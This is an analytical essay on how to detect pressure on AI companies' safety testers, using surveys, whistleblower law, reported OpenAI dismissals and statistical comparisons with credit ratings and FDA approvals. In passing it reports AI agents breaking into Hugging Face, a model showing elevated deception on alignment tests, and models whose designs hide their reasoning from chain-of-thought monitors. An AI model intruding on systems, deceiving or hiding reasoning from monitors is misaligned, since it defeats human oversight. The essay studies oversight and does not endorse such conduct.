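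In 2021 the FAA itself questioned a small sample of Boeing's certifying staff, and about 35% described problems such as pressure or obstacles to speaking openly with the regulator. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the crashes had ended the problem.

After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to convene an expert panel on how companies like Boeing certify their own aircraft. The panel reported in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examining seven surveys and holding over 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its certifying staff, and the panel thought this reduced the opportunity for interference. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. A survey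 percentage could not have identified these means of retaliation. Anyone who wants to protect AI testers can use this finding by checking who sets the testers' pay.

The best-known survey of government scientists comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In 2006 it sent questionnaires to 5,918 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and 997 (17%) replied. About 18% of respondents said someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information or their conclusions in an agency document. About 60% knew of cases in which commercial interests had inappropriately changed, or tried to change, an FDA decision. About 40% said they couldn't voice public-health concerns in public without fearing retaliation.

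The first two figures differ so much partly because they count different things. If an executive pressures one tester in a team of 20 and everybody hears about it, 5% of the team has experienced pressure and 100% knows of a case. Asking staff about their own experience is therefore much better for estimating how often pressure occurs, while asking about cases they know of is better for finding out whether they think it is normal.

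An advocacy group may attract people with grievances, but a government office found something similar. In 2002 the inspector general of the FDA's parent department surveyed nearly 400 of the agency's drug reviewers, and 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend its approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. The match with the later 18% is partly coincidence, since the questions and the groups differed.

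Internal auditors have more formal protection than most of these scientists, because many of them report to the board. For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Miller and Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 chief audit executives, who run internal audit departments. Some 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 17% said it had happened three times or more. About half had been told to stay away from a high-risk area. The 55% is not an annual rate, because it can cover a long career, and it presumably includes some auditors who refused. Still, an AI company shouldn't assume that reporting to the board will prevent such instructions.

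None of these surveys compared each unit's answers with its later failures. That would require survey results and failure records for many comparable units. The FDA, for example, could have checked whether the divisions that reported the most pressure later had to withdraw more of the drugs they had approved. But recording each person's division makes them easier to identify, and staff who fear being identified may not answer honestly.

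### People who don't answer, or don't dare to

The FDA survey shows how much a low response rate can matter. About 183 of the 997 people who replied had received an improper request. The true share could range from 3% (183 of 5,918), if none of the 4,921 scientists who did not reply had received one, to 86%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone is not enough to determine the true share.

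The low response rate could make the figure too high, if angry staff are more likely to fill in the questionnaire, or too low, if frightened staff are more likely to throw it away. A surveyor can get some idea of which by choosing a few dozen non-responders at random and making a serious effort to reach them. If their answers resemble those of the people who responded, the low response rate matters less.

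In a safety team, fear is probably the larger problem. Suppose a team has 15 members and the questionnaire asks for their field and their years at the company. There may be only one biologist who has been there for more than three years, and her manager will know which answers are hers. Companies often withhold results for groups below a minimum size, such as five or ten. This helps, but it doesn't protect staff from whoever holds the raw data. An outside organisation should therefore hold the data.

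### Counting without identifying anyone

A list experiment is a survey method in which nobody has to admit anything. The surveyor randomly divides the staff into two groups. The first group receives three harmless statements, such as "I worked on more than one model this year", and the second receives the same three plus a sensitive fourth: "A manager asked me to change a safety conclusion for non-technical reasons." People in both groups report how many of the statements are true for them, but not which ones.

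Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both. Any difference between the averages should then come from the fourth statement. Suppose the average is 1.2 with three items and 1.5 with four:

share who admit the sensitive item = 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, or about 30%.

With 40 people in each group, the first group's answers add up to 48 and the second group's to 60. The extra 12 come from roughly 12 people for whom the fourth statement is true, or about 30% of the second group. Neither the company nor the surveyor can tell who those people are.

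The method fails if the sensitive statement makes people count the harmless ones differently, or if they lie about the total. It also exposes anyone who answers "four", since that reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them. The surveyor therefore picks harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

The bigger difficulty for AI companies is precision. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, which is a reasonable guess for short lists, the 95% margin of error is

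1.96 × √(0.8²/40 + 0.8²/40) ≈ 0.35.

The estimate is then 30%, plus or minus 35 percentage points, so it can't rule out that nobody experienced pressure. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require about 500 people in each group. Asking 80 people directly already gives a margin of about 10 points, and if those 80 are the whole team, there is no sampling error at all. A list experiment is therefore worth using only if it makes people much more candid. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed three decades of list experiments and found that direct questions were typically off by less than 10 points. Most of those studies didn't ask people to accuse their own manager, though, and the bias could well be larger for questions that do.

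A different method, which automatically records a random portion of survey answers as complaints whatever the respondent says, seems better suited to small teams. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested it in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They told workers about the random recording, so workers knew that a recorded complaint didn't prove that any one person had complained. Reports of physical harassment rose almost fourfold compared with ordinary questions. Removing the identifiers of workers' teams had no significant effect, which suggests that people trust deniability more than a promise of anonymity.

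Since the surveyor knows how often the system records a false "yes", the true share is easy to recover:

true share = (recorded share − forced share) ÷ (1 − forced share).

If the system turns 20% of answers into "yes" and the survey records 44% "yes", the true share is (0.44 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 30%. With 80 people, the margin of error is about 14 points, compared with 35 for the list experiment. No frontier AI company appears to have tried either method on its safety staff.

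### What the rules require

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree, under Measure 8.3 of its safety chapter, to promote a healthy risk culture. The measure's example indicators include anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns about severe risks, aware of the channels for doing so, and familiar with the company's safety framework. Others are that staff can challenge decisions, that they have enough independence to assess risks without bias, and that the company acts on internal reports. A company should also remind workers of its whistleblower policy every year, and should not retaliate against a worker who gives the authorities information about severe risks that the worker has reasonable grounds to believe is true.

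Because these are only examples, a company can satisfy the measure without running a survey, and it doesn't have to publish one it does run. The survey the code describes would also miss a good deal, since staff may feel comfortable raising concerns that executives then ignore. It would be worth adding a question about whether anybody tried to change a conclusion in the past year.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is stronger but covers fewer people. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most of a safety team but not, for example, a product engineer who happens to discover a danger. A frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The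 employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it a monthly update. Officers and directors must see the reports at least every quarter. This partly solves the problem of directors not knowing that they should ask a question.

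The act's rule on proof is useful outside court too. An employee must first show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The rule allows for an employer having two motives at once. Illinois has its own whistleblower rules in SB 315. There, as in any similar law, it matters whom the law covers, whom those people may tell, and who has to prove the reason for a dismissal.

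OpenAI has published its internal policy on raising concerns, but no frontier company appears to have published a survey of whether its safety staff feel pressure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a staff survey on a different question, in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic used those answers as evidence in a safety verdict, so it would be good to know who saw them and whether anyone worried about giving the inconvenient answer.

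Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that they were 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier labs (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). This is only a rough measure of how many staff hold that view. The true share is presumably higher, because some people who agree with a petition won't put their name to it.

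### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In a letter to Sam Altman, 20 House Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The warnings came months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, also reports the lawmakers' complaint that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, in August, had left these warnings out.

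The October dismissals of Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni are harder to interpret. The two had led a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, both men's work that summer involved outsiders. Balesni helped write a proposal that companies should avoid model designs that hide this reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had OpenAI's authorisation to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was on the team that worked with METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had let investigate the Hugging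 Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source. Its investigators called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

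All three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

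Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says the three were dismissed because they put safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for having access to an executive's email. By her account, reported in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and IT staff had not removed it when she asked. She says she told the executive immediately after opening a sensitive email by mistake.

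OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces, its research leaders wrote that it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published. They said that OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private, that it forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas.

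A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang having access to the inbox. This doesn't match the reason Wang says she heard, unless the complaint was about how she used that access. Korbak responds that security-conscious people throughout Silicon Valley use disappearing messages. That may be true, but a company investigating a leak would still have grounds for concern if the relevant messages had been deleted automatically.

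Little has come to light since October that would settle the dispute. The House letter of 29 October gave OpenAI until 13 November to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. California sued three days after that deadline. In the lawsuit, the state's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation of the agent incidents by supplying redacted and mostly public material. The accusation doesn't concern staff, but the case could make internal messages public.

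Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, KJZZ reported. In November, however, OpenAI signed access agreements with four organisations, including METR. This is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI dismissed the three to get rid of outside evaluators, but much weaker evidence about whether it wanted to get rid of three critics.

### Telling retaliation from enforcement

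The question can take the same form as the definition of loyalty. Instead of holding the evidence about a model fixed, one holds the employee's conduct fixed:

retaliation = P(dismissed | broke the rule, had raised concerns) − P(dismissed | broke the rule in the same way, had not).

This difference is about zero if OpenAI enforced its information rule evenly, and large if the concerns were the reason. Knowing that the three broke the rule would not settle the matter, because a company can single out critics from among everyone who broke it.

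| Evidence | Expected if OpenAI enforced a rule | Expected if it retaliated |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | In writing before the messages, and clear about Signal and outside researchers | Vague, or written afterwards |
| What the three disclosed | Specific confidential material | Nothing that managers hadn't approved |
| Other staff who did the same | Similar penalties, whatever their opinions | Mild penalties, or none, for staff who hadn't criticised |
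| Choice of whom to investigate | Access records, contact with the suspected leaker | Public or internal criticism |
| Messages about the decision | Discuss the breach | Discuss the criticism |

The treatment of other staff would probably be the most informative evidence, and OpenAI should already have some of it, since its investigators spoke to more people than the three it dismissed. With so few people, though, even a pattern that looks damning could be chance. If ten employees, five of them critics, had used disappearing messages with outsiders, choosing three of the ten at random to dismiss would select only critics one time in twelve. An assessor would therefore want the internal messages as well.

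iFeng's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July. He doesn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he argues that the public needs to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. OpenAI could name the category, such as model designs or personnel matters, without revealing the content.

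Several facts cited in this dispute are weaker evidence than they seem. All three employees were outspoken about safety, which suggests retaliation, but an honest investigation would also have ended up with outspoken suspects. The suspected leak went to an outside safety researcher, and the employees who talk to such people are mostly those who care a lot about safety. The employer's refusal to explain itself is also weak evidence that it has something to hide, because an employer following its lawyers' advice would refuse too.

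OpenAI had already dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal, he said he had only given a harmless brainstorming document to three outside researchers. A second such dispute makes retaliation a somewhat more likely explanation, but disputes like these are also to be expected at a company with valuable secrets and a strict rule about them.

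The three fired researchers have considered a more innocent explanation. Part of Balesni wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That would not have been retaliation, but three people would still have lost their jobs without a good reason.

On the public evidence, the rule seems to have been less clear than OpenAI says. Investigating the Hugging Face attack was a new kind of work for the company, and the researchers' letter describes policies that were still being developed. But OpenAI also claims to know of a further breach that it hasn't described, and outsiders can't judge how likely that is without details. The dismissals are therefore poor evidence either way about whether OpenAI punishes staff for safety verdicts. None of the three people dismissed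 is known to have lost their job over a verdict on a particular model.

The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right. If employees can't tell which conversation their colleagues lost their jobs over, the safe course is to avoid all such conversations. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the matter, but OpenAI could test it with an anonymous survey, ideally one that repeats the questions from a survey done before October.

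Clearer rules would also help. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which thezvi called a key early test. Anthropic has partly done this. When it gave METR staff access similar to an employee's, it told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures, and employees can look up whether a topic is excluded. California's act, by contrast, does not include METR or independent researchers among the people an employee may safely tell, so a conversation with them is unprotected unless the employee also raises the danger with a superior or the authorities.

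### Why resignations are hard to interpret

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals. He had led the drafting of the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so few people knew more about how the company reached its safety conclusions. The Atlantic published his essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, on 3 October 2026.

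In the passages that thezvi quotes, Robinson mainly complains about a lack of expertise and care. He wrote that in three and a half years he never knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft flying or preventing reactor meltdowns. He wants frontier labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to ensure that more capable models will behave safely when people aren't looking, and that the science of doing so has to come before the models.

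Most of Robinson's criticism concerns competence rather than loyalty. If no one on the staff knows how aviation handles a dangerous system, their verdicts may be wrong even without pressure from leadership. Another charge is more relevant to pressure: OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", he wrote, and fails to achieve the level of care he considers necessary, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Leadership sets the launch schedule, and a schedule that allows too little time for testing leaves staff with less evidence. But Robinson doesn't dismiss his earlier work as a sham. He wrote that the need for outside expertise is new because today's systems are far more dangerous than those of six months before.

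OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Within days of the resignation, it had cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model had done badly on alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception. This is the informative kind of case described earlier, in which leadership presumably wanted a release and the evidence was against it.

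Readers also disagreed about Robinson's motives. iFeng reported that some online commenters demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Voice of Sikkim adds that Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. Money might explain why he could afford to leave, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI employs anyone with experience in nuclear safety, which a sceptic can check separately.

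Other departures have had different causes. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). In the same week Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in his farewell letter that the world was in peril but didn't specify why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted. Counting the safety-minded people who leave would miss the difference between these cases. Jan Leike's statement when he left OpenAI in 2024 was more useful. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports his complaint that his team was struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. A board could quickly check that complaint against the allocation records.

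Silence from departing staff is just as ambiguous. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. Others who left quietly in those years may have had no complaint, or may have kept quiet because they couldn't afford to lose their shares.

It is also hard to infer the motives of staff who stay. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental shift in the company's thinking, but that events moved too fast for this to be realistic. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a failing organisation can leave or object, and that loyalty makes them more likely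 to stay and object. A tester who stays out of loyalty to the organisation may therefore be the one arguing hardest against what its leadership wants, in meetings that outsiders never see.

Departures also distort the surveys. Suppose six members of a team of 20 have experienced undue pressure, so an honest survey finds 30%. Four of the six resign, and the company replaces them with newcomers whom nobody has yet pressured. The next survey finds two out of 20, or 10%. Leadership can report a large improvement in its safety culture even though only the respondents have changed. To avoid this, the surveyor has to ask everyone who left since the last round the same questions, and the company has to release them from any agreement that would stop them from answering.

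## Comparing safety verdicts with the written standard

Staff may be afraid to report pressure, and they cannot report a bias they are unaware of. An observer can avoid both problems by comparing each of the company's past verdicts with what the written standard required and with what leadership stood to gain.

Suppose two companies have each tested 20 models, and each safety team held back four. Team A held back the four riskiest models, and Team B the four with the least expected revenue. Both teams held back 20% of their models, so anyone who only counts refusals will conclude that they are equally strict.

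The number of ways to choose four models out of 20 is

20! ÷ (4! × 16!) = 4,845.

If Team A's refusals were unrelated to risk, the chance that they would fall on exactly the four riskiest models would be 1 in 4,845. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation of Team A's pattern and, for the same reason, of Team B's.

The test fails if the riskiest models also bring in the least revenue. If the four riskiest models are the four with the least revenue, the two teams' records are identical. Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If three of the four riskiest models are among the four with the least revenue, Team B holds back those three by looking only at revenue. A random draw of four models would include three or more of the riskiest in only 65 of 4,845 cases, or about one in 75, so Team B passes a standard statistical test of whether it responds to risk.

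How much safety and commercial interests overlap depends on the kind of risk. A model that ignores instructions is both dangerous and hard to sell, so a company has commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back. But when a model is dangerous because it can break into well-defended computers, the danger comes from capability, which customers pay for. A team's refusal to approve a very capable model is therefore much better evidence of whether it acts on standards or loyalty than its refusal to approve an unreliable one.

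An observer can also compare models of similar risk. If eight models scored close to the threshold and the team held back the four that would have earned least, a random choice of four would produce this result one time in 70. The risk scores must come from a source the team couldn't influence, because a team that wants to clear a profitable model may first give it a low score. A company that produces one major model every 110 days would also need six years to produce 20 models.

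Researchers who study credit ratings and drug approvals have had hundreds of decisions to work with.

### Ratings above what the agency's own model allowed

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices. Losses hit the junior slices first, so the senior slice can be very safe even if the pool isn't. Before the financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to certify the senior slice as AAA, the highest grade, and wanted that slice to be as large as possible.

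The agencies had a written standard for how large it could be. An analyst estimated how likely the loans were to default and how far they would default together, then simulated the pool's losses many times. The analyst next looked for the loss rate r that the pool would exceed only with some tiny probability. One agency's limit for a seven-year AAA slice was 0.08%. The rule was then

largest AAA share the model allows = 1 − r.

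If the pool was almost certain not to lose more than 30%, up to 70% of it could be AAA.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one agency's model results for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, and compared them with the ratings the agency gave:

adjustment = AAA share the agency approved − AAA share its model allowed.

On average, the agency approved 75.5% of the pool, compared with 63.4% under the model, a difference of 12.1 percentage points. This adjustment reduced the cushion of junior slices by a third, from 36.6% of the pool to 24.5%. About 84% of the adjustments were upward.

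An agency may have good reasons to depart from its model. Fitch described its ratings as "the result of a formal committee process and not simply model output", which is similar to the description of holistic judgment in OpenAI's framework. The agencies said that they also considered the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance against losses and access to emergency cash. Griffin and Tang found that these three factors together explained less than 1% of the variation in adjustments beyond what other factors already explained. They also found that a separate analysis of the CDO's cash flows had not justified the larger slices.

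The model's result explained far more. In the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the least AAA (42.6% on average), the agency added another 26.8 percentage points, but it added almost nothing where the model allowed the most. As a result, very different pools ended up with AAA slices of similar size.

This pattern could also be innocent, because a noisy model's lowest results will often be too low, and a sensible committee will raise them towards the average. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, because the adjustment is calculated by subtracting the model result, so a low result makes the adjustment larger. But a committee that was only correcting noise should also have lowered the highest results by a similar amount, and on average it didn't.

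Later performance provides a better check. CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more severe downgrades up to July 2009, though they should have done no worse than the others if the adjustments were correct. The estimates imply that each extra 10 points of adjustment raised the odds of a worse downgrade by roughly 20% to 40%, depending on which other factors are included. The pattern held after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue. They concede that they can't rule out some unknown factor closely related to the model's result.

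The agency also departed from its standard in a way the adjustments do not capture. It published the maximum default probability it would accept for each grade. Until about April 2007, only around 1% of its AAA slices met the published AAA limit, while over 90% met only the limit for AA, one grade lower. New deals after that date mostly complied. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change, and the agency kept judging its older deals by the looser limit. Someone who knew the published rule and read every rating would still have missed the problem, because it was in the inputs.

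Anyone with the model results and the final ratings could have seen the adjustments years earlier, without needing an incriminating message. The Securities and Exchange Commission had examined more than two million of the agencies' emails and found little beyond a few embarrassing ones. Griffin and Tang (2011) reported in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* that even within a single agency, the department that monitored existing deals used less favourable assumptions than the one that rated new deals.

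### When a rival is more lenient

We can't tell why an agency made large adjustments from their size alone. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, looked for the influence of competition. Banks could take their business to another agency, and some did. A former Moody's manager, Eric Kolchinsky, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the AAA ratings he wanted.

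The study used 716 CDOs with detailed inputs from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). The agencies' estimates of how likely the loans were to default differed by about 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would be linked differed by 57%. Yet across the wider market, among slices that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% by value.

Griffin and colleagues measured the pressure on an agency by how much more of a deal its rival's model allowed to be rated AAA. This is a better measure than the rival's final rating, which might itself have been a response to pressure, because each agency had fixed its methods before it saw the deal. When Moody's model allowed 10 points more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted upward by about 7 points. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's adjusted upward by about 3.5 points.

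The agencies may instead have been using information outside their models that happened to agree with the rival's view. Deals where the rival was stricter can help separate the explanations, since commercial pressure gives an agency no reason to follow a stricter rival. S&P responded less in those cases, but the difference was not quite statistically significant once the study controlled for other features of the deals. For Moody's, the difference was not significant either. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks often designed deals around Moody's model, which would make S&P appear to follow Moody's whether Moody's was stricter or more lenient.

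The stronger evidence again comes from what happened later. S&P's and Moody's adjustments each predicted that agency's own downgrades. Whichever agency had originally considered the loans riskier later downgraded the deal further. The agencies' first assessments had been informative, but the adjustments had hidden them.

An AI company faces a similar situation when a competitor releases a model of comparable ability with weaker safeguards. Its safety team may have seen nothing new in its own tests, but leadership now has a stronger reason to want a release. An observer could check whether verdicts more lenient than the written threshold allows become more common in the weeks after a rival's launch.

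### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The agency agreed to decide on most applications within a fixed time, and risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed these deadlines. People could see immediately when a decision was late, but might not discover for years that it was bad.

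Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, showed how strongly deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals. They calculated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it hadn't done so already. For urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and fell steeply by the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, there was no such peak in the sixth month. For ordinary drugs, the peak moved when the deadline changed from 12 months to 10, which is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

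The claim that the rush made drugs less safe is more controversial. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved close to the deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of others. A problem counted as serious if the drug left the market or needed a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American label. The FDA objected, and CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* quotes the agency's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, as saying that it would not approve a drug that wasn't ready and could always refuse.

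The FDA had also found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, but said that the FDA's own records were missing many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). The gap remained after the correction, but with numbers this small, reclassifying a handful of drugs would noticeably change the percentages.

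The 2012 study used 337 drugs and included an FDA priority rating, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons.

Difficult cases take longer, so drugs with unclear evidence may pile up near a deadline even if nobody is rushing. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also compared drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs that had taken about as long in the years before deadlines existed, and got similar results. But *Time Enough for Safety*, a published comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, found several clear errors in the data and argued that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. After correcting the data and including those factors, they found no robust or statistically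 significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so he had an interest in the agency's reputation, but that doesn't make his corrections wrong.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) provides some separate support. It found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, even without a formal quota. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The safest reading of all this work is that deadlines clearly change when regulators approve drugs and probably make some approvals worse, though nobody has established by how much.

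This can happen without anyone wanting to approve an unsafe drug. A reviewer who runs out of time has less evidence than the standard requires, and approves the drug based on the evidence available. An AI company's launch date can affect its safety team in the same way.

### Three checks on an AI company's record

*Departures from the threshold.* OpenAI fixes an indicative threshold for its automated tests in advance, then lets its Safety Advisory Group use judgment. This makes it possible to do what Griffin and Tang did. For every model, one records what the test score alone would have implied and what the group decided, and then calculates

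lenient share = departures that favoured release ÷ all departures.

If judgment only corrects errors in the tests, departures might go in both directions, but not necessarily equally often. If strict and lenient departures were equally likely, eight lenient ones out of eight would occur once in 256 times. OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a reason to expect more strict departures than lenient ones. But a company may deliberately set indicative thresholds low so that its testers look more closely at anything doubtful. Most of the alarms will then be false, and most departures will be lenient even if nobody is biased.

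So the direction of the departures needs the same follow-up as the ratings did, to see whether the models that the group cleared despite a high score later needed more corrections than other models. A correction could be a higher risk classification, new safeguards after release, or an incident of the kind the threshold was meant to prevent. If the cleared models did no worse than others, the group's judgment was probably good.

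*Decisions bunched before launches.* This check uses the launch date that leadership planned before testing began. The final launch date is useless here because a company can't release a model before its safety team has finished, so verdicts will always come before launches. An observer would compare verdicts given in the last week before the planned date with earlier or later verdicts on models with similar scores, and see which group needed more corrections.

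Small numbers are again a problem. Suppose 10 of 20 verdicts came just before the planned date, and four of the 20 models later needed correction, three of them from those 10. Chance alone would put at least three of the four in that group 29% of the time. The FDA research covered more than 300 drugs and still couldn't settle the matter. A company could get more cases by including decisions about internal use, training runs and individual safeguards. Several companies could also pool their records, as long as they agreed on what counts as a correction.

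It is easier to check how a team responds to lost time, such as whether a two-week delay in testing moved the launch by two weeks or led the team to drop some of the planned tests. A single case can be informative, because the test plan records what the team originally thought it needed.

When a company changes a safety rule after a test result, reviewers can apply both the old rule and the new one to the same results. If the company raised a threshold and no existing or planned model falls between the old and new levels, the change has had no effect yet. If the next model fails under the old rule and passes under the new one, the change decided the outcome, and whoever made the change should have to explain what new evidence justified it.

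It also matters whether a threshold was changed before or after the result was known. A later change isn't always suspicious, because a flaw in the threshold may only become apparent when a model reaches it. But a company that had already planned to fix the threshold would probably have some record of the flaw from before it knew the score. The published rule isn't enough for this check either, because the rule used in practice can change while the published one stays the same. The rating agency kept the same published limits for AAA for years while it used looser ones.

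### The retreat from promises to pause

The biggest changes to AI safety rules so far concern companies' promises to pause. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic's early policies committed it to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the world may be less safe.

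OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk after safeguards was High or lower. The 2025 version still halts development at Critical risk, but lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

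Google DeepMind argued in its 2025 framework that one developer's precautions achieve little unless others take them too, and said that its own adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold, but it defined its thresholds by what the model would *uniquely* enable someone to do. If a rival released an equally capable model, Meta's model could therefore fall below the threshold without having changed.

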